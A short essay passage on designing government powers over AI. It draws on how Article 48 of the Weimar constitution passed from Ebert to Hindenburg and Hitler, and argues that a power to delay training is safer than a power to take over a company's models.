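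Emergency powers can pass to people their designers would not have trusted, as happened in Germany. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures to restore public order, and President Ebert used it many times to defend the new republic. In July 1932 President Hindenburg used it to remove the Social Democratic government of Prussia, and in February 1933 he used it to suspend civil liberties at Hitler's request. Anyone designing powers over AI should assume that their opponents will eventually hold them. A power to delay training is safer in this respect than a power to take over a company's models, because a bad government could do much less with it.
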